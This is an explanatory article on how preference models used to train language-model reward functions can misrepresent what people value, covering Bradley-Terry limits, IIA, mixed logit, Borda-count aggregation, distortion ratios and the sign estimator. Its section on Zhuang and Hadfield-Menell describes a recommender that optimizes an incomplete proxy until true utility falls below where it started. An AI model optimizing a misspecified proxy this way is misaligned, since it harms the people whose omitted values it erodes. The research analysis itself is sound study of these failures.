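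A developer can meet this condition by design, for example by generating good answers with one system and bad answers with another. If the developer makes each better answer by editing the worse one, the two answers are no longer independent and the model may not fit. Even if the model fits exactly, its scores may not measure what people value. With two separate generators, the scores reflect how the generators' outputs differ, and that difference matches human preferences only as well as the labels "good" and "bad" do.

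A larger neural network doesn't remove the restriction, because each answer still gets only one score. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of preferences with the same closest Bradley-Terry model, which fits the first set exactly but not the second. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set and from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so an analyst couldn't tell from the scores alone that the model fit the second set poorly.

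### Linear utility

In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied people who rate an item on several criteria and then give it an overall score, as hotel guests and peer reviewers do. They assumed only that a higher rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score, and asked how badly simpler models can misrepresent such preferences.

A guest might rate location and cleanliness from 1 to 5 and give an overall score equal to the lower of the two, so a good location can't make up for a dirty room. If all 25 combinations of ratings are equally common, the linear function closest to this guest's scores, by squared error, is half the location rating plus half the cleanliness rating, minus 0.8.

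| Location | Cleanliness | Guest's score | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.2 |

The fitted model scores the first two hotels equally and the third above the first, but the guest would do neither. A million more ratings would not change these scores.

Analysts often extend the linear model by giving each criterion its own curve, multiplying criteria together or transforming the total. Kitch and Shah's main bias theorem covers all these extensions. With at least two criteria and four levels for each, there are preferences for which even the best model in this extended class has a mean squared error above a constant that doesn't depend on the number of criteria or levels. Since overall scores run from 0 to 1, the largest possible error is 1.

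The proof uses orderings that the restricted model cannot produce. Suppose a guest prefers a hotel rated 1 for location and 2 for cleanliness to one with the ratings swapped. A linear model must then give cleanliness the larger weight, which implies that the guest also prefers a hotel rated 2 for location and 3 for cleanliness to one with those ratings swapped. It therefore cannot represent a guest who cares more about cleanliness in poor hotels but more about location in decent ones. A model with separate curves for location and cleanliness could, but Kitch and Shah construct more intricate orderings that even these extended models cannot represent, and enough of them that the error does not average out. For rankings, they similarly prove that a model with curves but no products of criteria can put a constant fraction of all pairs in the wrong order.

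Kitch and Shah describe the error as equal to that of random guessing up to a constant factor. The theorem doesn't give the size of that factor, so the guaranteed error could be small. It also concerns the least favourable preferences, and real ones may be closer to linear, though some evidence suggests that many are not linear. In 2025, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about who should get a donated kidney, and 10 of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Researchers who assume linearity seldom check it. In a survey that Kitch and Shah cite, only 15 of 83 biomedical papers that needed such a check directly reported one.

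#### Weights that depend on the sample

Linear models are popular partly because their weights seem to show what matters most to people. Suppose that reviewers accept a paper only if it is both novel and feasible. An analyst codes each criterion as 0 or 1 and fits $a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2$ by least squares, with $x_1$ for novelty and $x_2$ for feasibility. The sample has 40 papers that are both novel and feasible, 40 that are only novel and 10 that are only feasible. The fitted weights are 0.17 for novelty and 0.67 for feasibility, even though the two criteria matter equally to the reviewers.

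The 40 rejected papers that were only novel lower the novelty weight, while only 10 papers lower the feasibility weight. In this model, the ratio of the weights is the inverse of the ratio of those two counts, so a larger sample with the same proportions gives the same wrong answer. Adding an intercept helps only partly, because even with 40 more papers that are neither novel nor feasible, feasibility still gets 2.5 times the weight of novelty.

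Kitch and Shah prove that such errors can reverse the order of importance even when the data contain no noise. They apply the result to work by Lane and colleagues (2023), who inferred from regression weights that evaluators with expertise in only one of two relevant fields put more weight on novelty than evaluators with expertise in both. The theorem shows that the regression weights could point this way even if the opposite were true, but not that this happened in the study.

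#### How the error grows with the data

Kitch and Shah then simulated three utility functions that economists commonly use. Each has two criteria with five levels and weights $a_i$ drawn at random between 1 and 2:

- **Linear:** the weighted sum of the ratings, so a gain on one criterion can always make up for a loss on the other.
- **Leontief:** the smallest of the weighted ratings $a_i x_i$, like the hotel guest's rule.
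- **Cobb-Douglas:** the product of the ratings raised to the powers $a_i$, so a gain on one criterion is worth more when the other is high.

One study compared linear regression with a method that can fit any non-decreasing function but is penalized for departing from the nearest linear one. Cross-validation sets the strength of the penalty. When utility was linear, the two methods had similar errors even with 50 ratings, so the extra flexibility did little to reduce accuracy. With the other two utility functions tested, linear regression stopped improving at around 400 ratings. For Leontief preferences, its error was 1.2 times that of the flexible method at 50 ratings and more than 13 times at 1,000.

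With 50 ratings, then, an analyst would lose little by assuming linear utility and might see no reason to doubt that assumption. Flexible methods compare less favourably as criteria are added. The error bound that Kitch and Shah prove for their flexible method shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of ratings and $d$ the number of criteria, so halving the bound takes about 4 times as much data with two criteria and 64 times as much with six.

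### Similar options and the logit formula

The logit model also restricts how choices change when the set of options changes. Dividing the probability of one option by that of another gives

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = \exp\big(\kappa(V_i - V_j)\big)$$

The sum over all options cancels from the ratio of two options' choice probabilities, so the ratio is the same whatever else is available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate the problem with three possible guesses at a person's favourite pet, "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people prefer dogs, a logit model fitted to only "dog" and "cat" gives them equal scores. Adding "feline" with the same score cuts the predicted share for "dog" from a half to a third, although nobody's preferences have changed. Actual cat lovers would split between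 the two synonyms, and "dog" would keep its half.

This matters for reward models because text is full of near-synonyms. Suppose 60% of people want an informative answer and 40% want a concise one, and each person is indifferent between answers of the kind they want. When people are shown one answer of each kind, they choose the informative one 60% of the time. The concise answer's fitted score minus the informative answer's is then $\ln(0.4/0.6) = -0.41$, which correctly ranks the informative answer first.

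If the same people see two informative answers and one concise one, the 60% who prefer informative answers split evenly between the two, so each gets 30% and the concise one gets 40%. To match these shares, the logit model must score the concise answer $\ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29$ higher than each informative one. A system trained to maximize this score would give concise answers, although most people prefer informative ones.

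Xu and colleagues tested this with a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. For the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", GPT-3.5 supplied concise answers and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the human judges, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. One training set had 800 questions with one concise and one informative answer, and another had 800 questions with one concise and three informative answers. In both, the simulated judges picked an informative answer about 70% of the time.

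After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of 1,000 test comparisons. After training on sets of four, it did worse than chance, because it tended to score the concise answers higher. The experiment used a single prompt and no human judges, though Xu and colleagues say other prompts led to similar results. The reversal also follows from the arithmetic, because three informative answers sharing 70% get about 23% each, less than the concise answer's 30%.

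Most developers collect comparisons between two answers, which avoids this failure. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert a choice from a longer list into several pairwise choices, but warn that this may have its own flaws.

Some training methods fail even when people compare only two messages at a time. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the variety of preferences in a population, has no separate reward model and scores each message by the logarithm of the language model's own probability of writing it. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short idea to a long one. The method then makes each short message 1.5 times as probable as each long one. If there are 10 ways to write the short idea and 100 ways to write the long one, their total probabilities are in the ratio 15 to 100, and the model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect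 such methods to favour long messages, because there are usually far more ways to word a long message than a short one.

### How many attributes a mixed logit needs

A mixed logit relaxes IIA for the population as a whole. Each person's choices still follow the logit formula, but dog lovers and cat lovers have different weights, so most people who pick "feline" when it is added would otherwise have picked "cat". This seems to solve the problem in general, because McFadden and Train proved that a mixed logit with suitable attributes can approximate any random utility model.

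*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) establishes how many attributes "suitable" requires when the options are a fixed, finite list. If $|J|$ is the number of options and $K$ the number of attributes, a mixed logit can approximate every random utility model across all sets of options only if

$$K \geq |J| - 1$$

Meeting this count is usually sufficient as well as necessary. The exact condition is that no option's attributes are a weighted average of the other options' attributes, where the weights add up to 1 but may be negative. Yes-or-no attributes can violate this condition even when the count is high enough, so an analyst using them should check it directly.

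A random utility model describes a population of people who each rank the options, so a mixed logit can match every such model only if it can reproduce every ranking. Suppose three phones differ only in price. With linear utility, a person who likes low prices ranks the cheapest first, and a person who likes high prices ranks the most expensive first. No weight on price puts the middle phone first, however many kinds of people the model includes.

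With four products and two attributes, each product is a point on a plane, and a person's two taste weights define a direction. The ranking is the order of the points along that direction. As the direction turns through a full circle, the ranking changes only when two products tie. Each of the six pairs of products ties twice, so the model can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings.

The result holds for any distribution of taste weights and for the usual alternatives to logistic noise. Adding a constant for each product to capture appeal that the attributes miss does not help either. Such constants can make even a plain logit match any market shares when all the products are on sale. The failure appears when the set of options changes, so an analyst can learn little from a perfect fit to current sales about what customers will do when a product disappears.

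This doesn't contradict McFadden and Train, whose proof allows an unlimited number of squares, products and higher powers of the original attributes. Adding their squares and product turns two attributes into five, which is more than enough for four options. Many applied studies still use only the original attributes.

#### The retailer and the wrong DVD

*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* takes four DVDs from a sales data set and describes each by its price per disc and its number of helpful review votes. As the geometry predicts, a linear mixed logit can't reproduce 12 of the 24 possible rankings. The error measure squares the gaps between true and fitted choice probabilities, adds them up within each set of options, averages over the sets and takes the square root, giving a maximum of 1.41. If everyone shares one of those 12 rankings, the best linear mixed logit without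 product constants has an error between about 0.39 and 0.69. If half the population has such a ranking and the other half has its exact reverse, the error is still between 0.19 and 0.30, even with product constants. Adding the squares and the product of the two attributes to the utility function reduces all these errors to zero.

The restriction also limits how many customers can switch to a particular alternative when a product disappears. In a linear mixed logit without product constants, at most 13.8% of all customers can move from product 1 to product 3, and at most 11.1% can move from product 2 to option 4. Most other pairs have practically no limit.

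Suppose a shop sells products 1, 2 and 3, and option 4 is to buy nothing. Half of the customers rank the options 3, 4, 1, 2. A quarter rank them 1, 3, 2, 4, and the last quarter 2, 4, 3, 1. Product 3 earns the highest profit, followed by 1 and then 2. The shop has to drop either product 1 or product 2.

| | Buy product 3 | Buy product 1 | Buy product 2 | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three on the shelf | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
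| Without product 1 | 75% | – | 25% | 0% |
| Without product 2 | 50% | 25% | – | 25% |

Dropping product 1 is better, because its buyers move to the most profitable product and the shop loses no sales. But a linear mixed logit can't predict that a quarter of all customers will switch from product 1 to product 3, or that a quarter will leave if the shop drops product 2. It may predict that most buyers of product 2 will switch to products 1 and 3. The manager would then drop product 2 and lose a quarter of the shop's customers. If the profit per sale is 4 dollars for product 1, 3 dollars for product 2 and 5 dollars for product 3, this mistake costs 100 dollars per 100 customers, out of a possible 450.

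The customers in this example are invented. The limit of 11.1% was calculated for a fourth DVD, which the example replaces with the option of buying nothing. The limits on switching also disappear if the analyst can set the product constants freely. The example therefore shows how a shop can make a wrong decision, but not how often shops do so.

Adding terms can remedy this, but each new term brings another distribution of weights to estimate. For all 15 DVDs in the data set, the model would need 14 attributes. Price and votes can supply that many only if the model includes every power and product of the two up to the fourth degree. The paper warns against adding terms carelessly and recommends cross-validation or penalties to control the extra variance.

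### Optimizing a utility function with missing attributes

A model can have the right weight on every attribute it includes and still lead to bad decisions because of what it omits. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of money and time from trips on equally crowded buses. Leaving out comfort doesn't make predictions about those buses worse. But if the bus company uses the model to redesign its service, it may take out seats to carry more passengers at lower fares. The model would then overestimate how much passengers benefit, because it includes the lower fares but not the discomfort.

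Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed when optimizing an incomplete utility function ends badly. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world and want more of each. Because resources are limited, beyond some point one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. A machine receives a proxy utility function that covers only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to increase that function as far as possible.

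Their example is a content recommendation system. People value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only advertising revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Say the system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and the other two attributes at 6.8, for a true utility of 17.6. It raises revenue and engagement equally by taking resources equally from the other two. At first this helps, because people gain more from the increases in revenue and engagement than they lose elsewhere. True utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two reach zero. True utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

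The loss stops there because negative values would use up resources too in this example. In the general model, omitted attributes can fall much further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any level one cares to name, provided that two conditions hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can ensure this: as an attribute grows, the utility gained per unit of resources falls toward zero.
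- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do that much damage.

This result holds however the machine optimizes and however accurate the proxy is on the attributes it includes, but it depends on optimization continuing to the limit. In the recommender example, a system that stopped halfway would have left people better off.

The harm also disappears if the machine holds the omitted attributes fixed. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, as long as the two are equal when those attributes are at their starting values. In the bus example, the company could change fares and timetables but not the seats.

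Another solution is to update the proxy as the world changes. At each step, people choose the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, and the machine optimizes those for a short time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility then rises, as long as the machine doesn't waste resources, moves slowly relative to the updates, and some attributes still matter more than others. If the machine could waste resources, it might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off at once.

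Combining the two remedies leads to the best achievable state in their model. People tell the machine which attributes currently have the highest and lowest value per unit of resources, and the machine trades one for the other while leaving everything else unchanged. This requires people to know how much each attribute matters at every step, and the machine to avoid affecting a large and perhaps unknown set of things that nobody has written down.

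## Fitting one utility function to people who disagree

Even a large reward model normally gives each answer one score for everyone. When people disagree, that score has to combine their preferences, and it can favour an answer that is worse on average.

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B by 2 units of utility, and 30% prefer B by 6 units. The average utility of A minus that of B is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4, so average utility favours B. With choice sharpness κ set to 1, people in the larger group pick A with probability σ(2) = 0.881, and people in the smaller group pick it with probability σ(−6) = 0.002. A therefore wins 0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.002 = 62% of all comparisons. To match that share, a reward model trained on the pooled comparisons scores A higher than B by ln(0.617/0.383) = 0.48. A language model trained on those scores learns to give answer A.

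The reward model predicts the choices perfectly, so testing it on held-out comparisons would not expose the error, which comes from the shape of the logistic curve. An indifferent person picks A half the time. A preference of 2 units moves that probability by 38 percentage points, and a preference of 6 units moves it by almost 50, the maximum. A preference three times as strong therefore counts only 1.3 times as much. If the smaller group preferred B by 600 units, A would still win 62% of comparisons.

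Noisier choices would make the pooled model more accurate in this example:

| Choice sharpness κ | Comparisons won by A | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | B |
| 0.35 | 50% | about equal |
| 1 | 62% | A |
| very large | 70% | A |

When two options are nearly tied, the choice curve is almost straight, so people's noisy choices reveal how strongly they prefer one option. If people always pick the option they prefer, their choices reveal only which one that is, and pooling those choices amounts to a majority vote.

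Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, worked out what happens when utility is a weighted sum of many attributes. If the differences $x$ between pairs of answers follow a normal distribution centred on zero, pooled training recovers taste weights proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w(\beta)\,\beta\big], \qquad w(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma'(\beta \cdot x)\big]$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic curve. This slope equals $p(1-p)$, the variance of a choice made with probability $p$, so people whose choices are hard to predict get more weight than people whose choices are firm. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the model ignores people with extremely strong preferences. Their formula implies something milder. As preferences grow, $w(\beta)$ falls in inverse proportion to their strength, so a person's influence levels off, as it does in the example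 with two answers.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) gave the general account of this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the judge's identity, the standard the judge was told to apply, facts that only the judge can see, and passing errors of judgment.

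Their main theorem identifies the rule by which a Bradley-Terry model combines preferences across hidden contexts. If all pairs of options are equally common in the data, the learned scores rank the options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins a comparison:

$$B(i) = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j} P(i \succ j)$$

Here $|J|$ is the number of options, and comparing an option with itself counts as one half. The Borda count is a voting rule, usually defined as giving an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it.

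The reason is short. With a squared penalty of strength $\lambda$, the fitted scores satisfy

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) + \lambda r_i = \sum_{j \neq i} P(i \succ j)$$

for every option $i$. The right side is the option's actual rate of wins, added up over its rivals, and the left side is the predicted rate plus the pull of the penalty. Since the left side increases with $r_i$, an option that wins more often must get a higher score. This holds for any $\lambda$, so in this setting a penalty compresses the scores without changing their order. All the reordering comes from the restriction to one score.

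Ranking by the Borda count can go against both average utility and the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options, in which people always choose what they prefer:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

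Option 1 has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to either alternative, but option 2 gets the highest score because it beats option 3 so often. The rule also rewards lying. If the 60% who like option 1 best claimed to prefer option 3 to option 2, the Borda count of option 2 would drop to 0.40 and option 1 would win.

An option's Borda count can also be written as its average percentile across people, where each person's percentile comes from ranking all the options by their own utilities. A person's favorite option therefore gets the top percentile whether they like it slightly more than the runner-up or it would change their life.

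Fitting one utility function to everyone can poorly serve people with unusual needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of them have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. Including it would raise average utility by 1.2, but students would prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons.

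The pooled scores do rank options by average utility in some cases, for example, when people's departures from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option, such as a normal or uniform one. Disagreement then acts like ordinary noise. The college example violates this condition because students disagree far more about grant information than about most other advice.

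No method of analysing the same data can solve the problem in general. Suppose option 1 is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the people value option 2 at 3 and the other half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Option 2 is therefore better on average in the first population and option 1 in the second. But if people always choose what they prefer, each option wins half of the comparisons in both populations, so anonymous choices can't be used to distinguish them. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended this impossibility to any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with utility, which includes the logit.

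### A spread of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues responded with a method that at least detects disagreement. In place of a single score, the reward model gives each option a normal distribution of scores with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, and predicts

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{s_i^2 + s_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread represents disagreement between contexts, so it doesn't vanish as data accumulate. A second version spreads probability over ten fixed scores.

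The first test used simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, it was either double the number or zero, with equal probability, so average utility still equalled the number. Ordinary training produced scores that closely followed the Borda count, which ranks an option at 0.9 equal to one at 0.4. The new method correctly estimated a wide spread of utilities for the options above 0.8.

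The larger test used a data set from the AI company Anthropic, in which judges had compared some pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The combined training data didn't specify which standard applied to each pair, but the prompts revealed it, because most of those in the harmlessness set were attempts to provoke harmful answers. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. This hid the standard, but it also made the conflict between the two standards sharper than in the original data.

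They then trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One answer in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52% | 73% |
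| Single score | Harmlessness | 4% | 50% |
| Single score | Both | 25% | 68% |
| Ten-score distribution, ranked by mean | Both | 32% | 66% |
| Ten-score distribution, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13% | 66% |

The last column comes from a separate test on ordinary prompts. The new method detected the conflict without explicit information about it. In the version with normal distributions, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness alone, 77% on harmlessness alone, and 53% on both.

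The reward model became safer when answers were ranked by the 1st percentile of the learned distribution, which penalizes answers that do badly by either standard. Learning a distribution was not enough by itself, since ranking by the mean did worse than a single score. Ranking by the 1st percentile suits a developer who wants answers to be both helpful and harmless. But if the hidden context is the judge's identity, the same rule nearly gives a veto to whoever likes an answer least, which is a different aim from raising average utility.

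### The distortion ratio

How much average utility can pooling cost? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, answered this with a measure from the theory of voting. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by a Bradley-Terry model with the same sharpness κ. A method's distortion ratio is

$$\max_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility that the method delivers}}$$

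with unlimited data. A ratio of 2 means that in some population people get half the average utility they could have had.

The opening example fits this framework if we divide all the utilities by 6 and set κ to 6. If each person gets zero from the answer they like less, the averages are 0.23 for A and 0.30 for B, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.29. But if the larger group gets 1 from A and 0.67 from B, the averages are 0.70 and 0.77, and the ratio is 1.10. People make the same choices in both cases, so we can't learn the ratio from comparisons, because it depends on how good the options are in absolute terms.

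Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}}$$

which is close to κ/2 when κ is large. The formula measures how far the logistic curve bends. A tiny preference changes the choice probability by κ/4 per unit of utility, while the largest possible preference, of 1 unit, changes it by only σ(κ) − 1/2. Dividing the first number by the second gives $D(\kappa)$, the most by which choice data can understate strong preferences relative to weak ones.

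The proof constructs a population in which this happens in full. At κ = 4.6, a person picks their worst option over their best 1% of the time. About 2.3% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 97.7% get nothing from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. Every comparison then comes out 50–50, even though the special answer's average utility is 2.34 times that of any other answer. No method can therefore do better than guess which answer is special, and with many answers a guess is almost always wrong.

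When each person gives two or more comparisons, the same limit applies to the standard methods and to any other method that avoids favouring an answer that loses to all others. A method that tracked each person's choices might do better.

Gölz and colleagues show that the ratio for standard reward learning is at most $D(\kappa)^2$ when the trained model can move any distance from its starting point, and at least about κ when κ is large. $D(\kappa)$ is squared in the upper bound because the Borda count compares answers indirectly, by how each does against all the others. Direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same ratio.

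| κ | Chance of picking the worst option over the best | Lowest ratio any method can guarantee | Upper bound for standard reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

In practice, developers keep the trained model close to its starting point, usually by penalizing the KL divergence between the two. The ratio can then grow exponentially in κ. Suppose almost all comparisons set answer 1 or answer 2 against a third answer that most people love. The scores of answers 1 and 2 then depend almost entirely on how often each beats answer 3. Most people get utility 1/κ from answer 1 and none from answer 2, but a small minority loves answer 2 and gets no utility from the others. The minority nearly always picks answer 2 over answer 3, while the majority almost never picks either answer 1 or answer 2 over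 it, so even a small minority can give answer 2 a higher score than answer 1.

This would do no harm if the model could give the third answer, which has the highest score. But if the starting model almost never produces it, the limit leaves only the other two, and training picks answer 2. When the minority is just large enough to reverse the order, answer 1 is about 6 times as good on average when κ is 4.6 and about 640 times as good when κ is 10. Gölz and colleagues also show that the ratio has no upper bound if the two answers in a comparison aren't drawn independently.

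An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves $D(\kappa)$, the best possible guarantee, with or without the limit and however the pairs are drawn. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats in more than half of comparisons, without giving the answers scores. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that this corresponds to maximal lotteries, a voting rule described by Fishburn in 1984. In the table with three options, Nash learning picks option 1, which standard reward learning does not pick. It doesn't help in the opening example, where it also picks A because A wins most comparisons.

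#### From the worst case to the usual one

These ratios are for the worst-case populations, so they don't measure the typical loss. The general lower bound comes from an unusual population in which nearly everyone gets almost no utility from any answer.

The exponential result also needs special conditions. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced it to a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the starting model tends to give. They analysed a version of reward learning that caps extreme scores. When the compared answers come from the starting model itself, this method's ratio is at most proportional to κ, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. With a mismatch, the ratio grows roughly in proportion to κ times a measure of the mismatch, in a case they describe as representative. Developers who collect comparisons of their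 own model's answers are therefore much safer than those who reuse comparisons of other models' answers.

Measuring the actual loss requires data on how much people like things, as well as what they choose. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities, derived one comparison from each person in the training data, and measured the results on the ratings of held-out people. They assumed noiseless choices, for which the theoretical ratio is infinite.

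The study compared what each of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, got with the best single mixture of coffees for that group. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group could have had 1.28 times as much utility from its best mixture. A method that gave different mixtures to different groups cut this ratio to 1.08, but serving all four coffees at random gave 1.12, which was also better than Nash learning. Part of the group's loss under Nash learning comes from serving everyone the same mixture, and even perfect knowledge of utilities wouldn't remove that part. The study also kept every mixture fairly close to random, which limited how badly any method could do.

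### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues accept that average utility can't be recovered in general and ask when it can. They assume that tastes are symmetric around the average, so for every person who differs from it in one direction, another differs equally in the opposite direction. The normal distributions common in mixed logit models satisfy this assumption. When it holds, the answer with the higher average utility wins more than half of comparisons, so the majority's choice reliably identifies the better answer on average, but the size of the majority doesn't reliably measure how much better it is.

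A Bradley-Terry model tries to match the sizes. The sign estimator uses only the directions, and picks the utility function $u$ that agrees with as many choices as possible by maximizing

$$\sum_t c_t \,\text{sign}\big(u(y_t) - u(y'_t)\big)$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the person chose answer $y_t$ and −1 if they chose $y'_t$. A wrong prediction costs the same however confident it was.

The two methods can differ even when tastes are symmetric. In one example from the paper, half the population has taste weights of 2 and −1 on two attributes, and the other half has weights of 0 and 1. The average weight is 1 on the first attribute and 0 on the second. Pooled training gives the first group less influence because its preferences are stronger, so the second attribute ends up with about 23% of the first attribute's weight. With unlimited data, the sign estimator gives the second attribute no weight.

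The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people from a collection of "digital twins", each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a summary of each person's answers, estimated how likely that person was to prefer one answer over another in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated these functions as the truth. They did not impose symmetry.

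In a test on people simulated by a language model, with about 200,000 training comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was 63 degrees for the pooled model and 41 degrees for the sign estimator, where 90 degrees would mean the two were unrelated. The pooled model ordered 12% of pairs differently from average utility, and the sign estimator 8%. So, at least in this simulation, even a model whose weights pointed in a very different direction from the true average ordered 88% of pairs correctly. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between people, the share of misordered pairs rose to 18% for the pooled model and 11% for the sign estimator.

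Aouad and colleagues prove that the method's error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data, rather than the usual four. The objective jumps whenever a prediction changes sign, so in practice they replace it with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training.

Symmetry is also a strong assumption in the cases that motivate the concern. In the opening example, 70% of people lie 2.4 units above the average difference and 30% lie 5.6 units below it. The sign estimator would follow the majority and choose A, and it would also leave out the Pell Grant.

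### Is average utility the right target?

All of this assumes that any departure from average utility is an error. Aouad and colleagues cite the classic argument for that standard, a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that individuals and society both choose consistently among gambles, society treats people alike, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then society must rank gambles by the sum of individual utilities. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns utilities over gambles, while the utilities in a reward model describe definite outcomes.

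Shirali and colleagues argue that because choices depend only on differences in utility, they don't reveal the overall level of each group's utilities. An average ranks answers the same way whatever those levels are, but maximizing the utility of the worst-off group doesn't. They prove that, among rules that score an answer only by the utilities people get from it, only weighted averages give a definite ranking. Equal weights are then the natural choice for the average.

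Unknown choice sharpness causes more trouble. Choices depend only on the product of sharpness and utility, so the smaller group in the opening example might prefer B by just 2 units and choose three times as sharply, perhaps because its members read more carefully. Every choice probability would stay the same, but the average utility difference would be 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 in favour of A, and the pooled model would be right. Asking each person thousands of such questions wouldn't show which description is true, although other evidence, such as response times, might. The claim that pooling misjudges the population therefore requires assuming that everyone chooses equally sharply, or finding some other way to compare how strongly different people feel. Converting utility into willingness to pay removes sharpness, but it treats a dollar as equally valuable to rich and poor people.

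A developer might reasonably refuse to make such comparisons and give each person similar influence, as voting does. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues criticise pooling with an example that can also support it. One third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third has the reverse preferences, and the last third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average, at 1.33, but pooled training favours the medium one. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity, but the medium summary is also the only one that everyone values above 0.

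Pooling doesn't reliably follow majorities, which makes it hard to defend as a kind of majority rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that standard reward learning does follow them if a single person labels each comparison, but then the recorded majority for each pair is only that person's opinion. When many people judge the same pairs, pooled training can reject an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, as it does with option 1 in the table.

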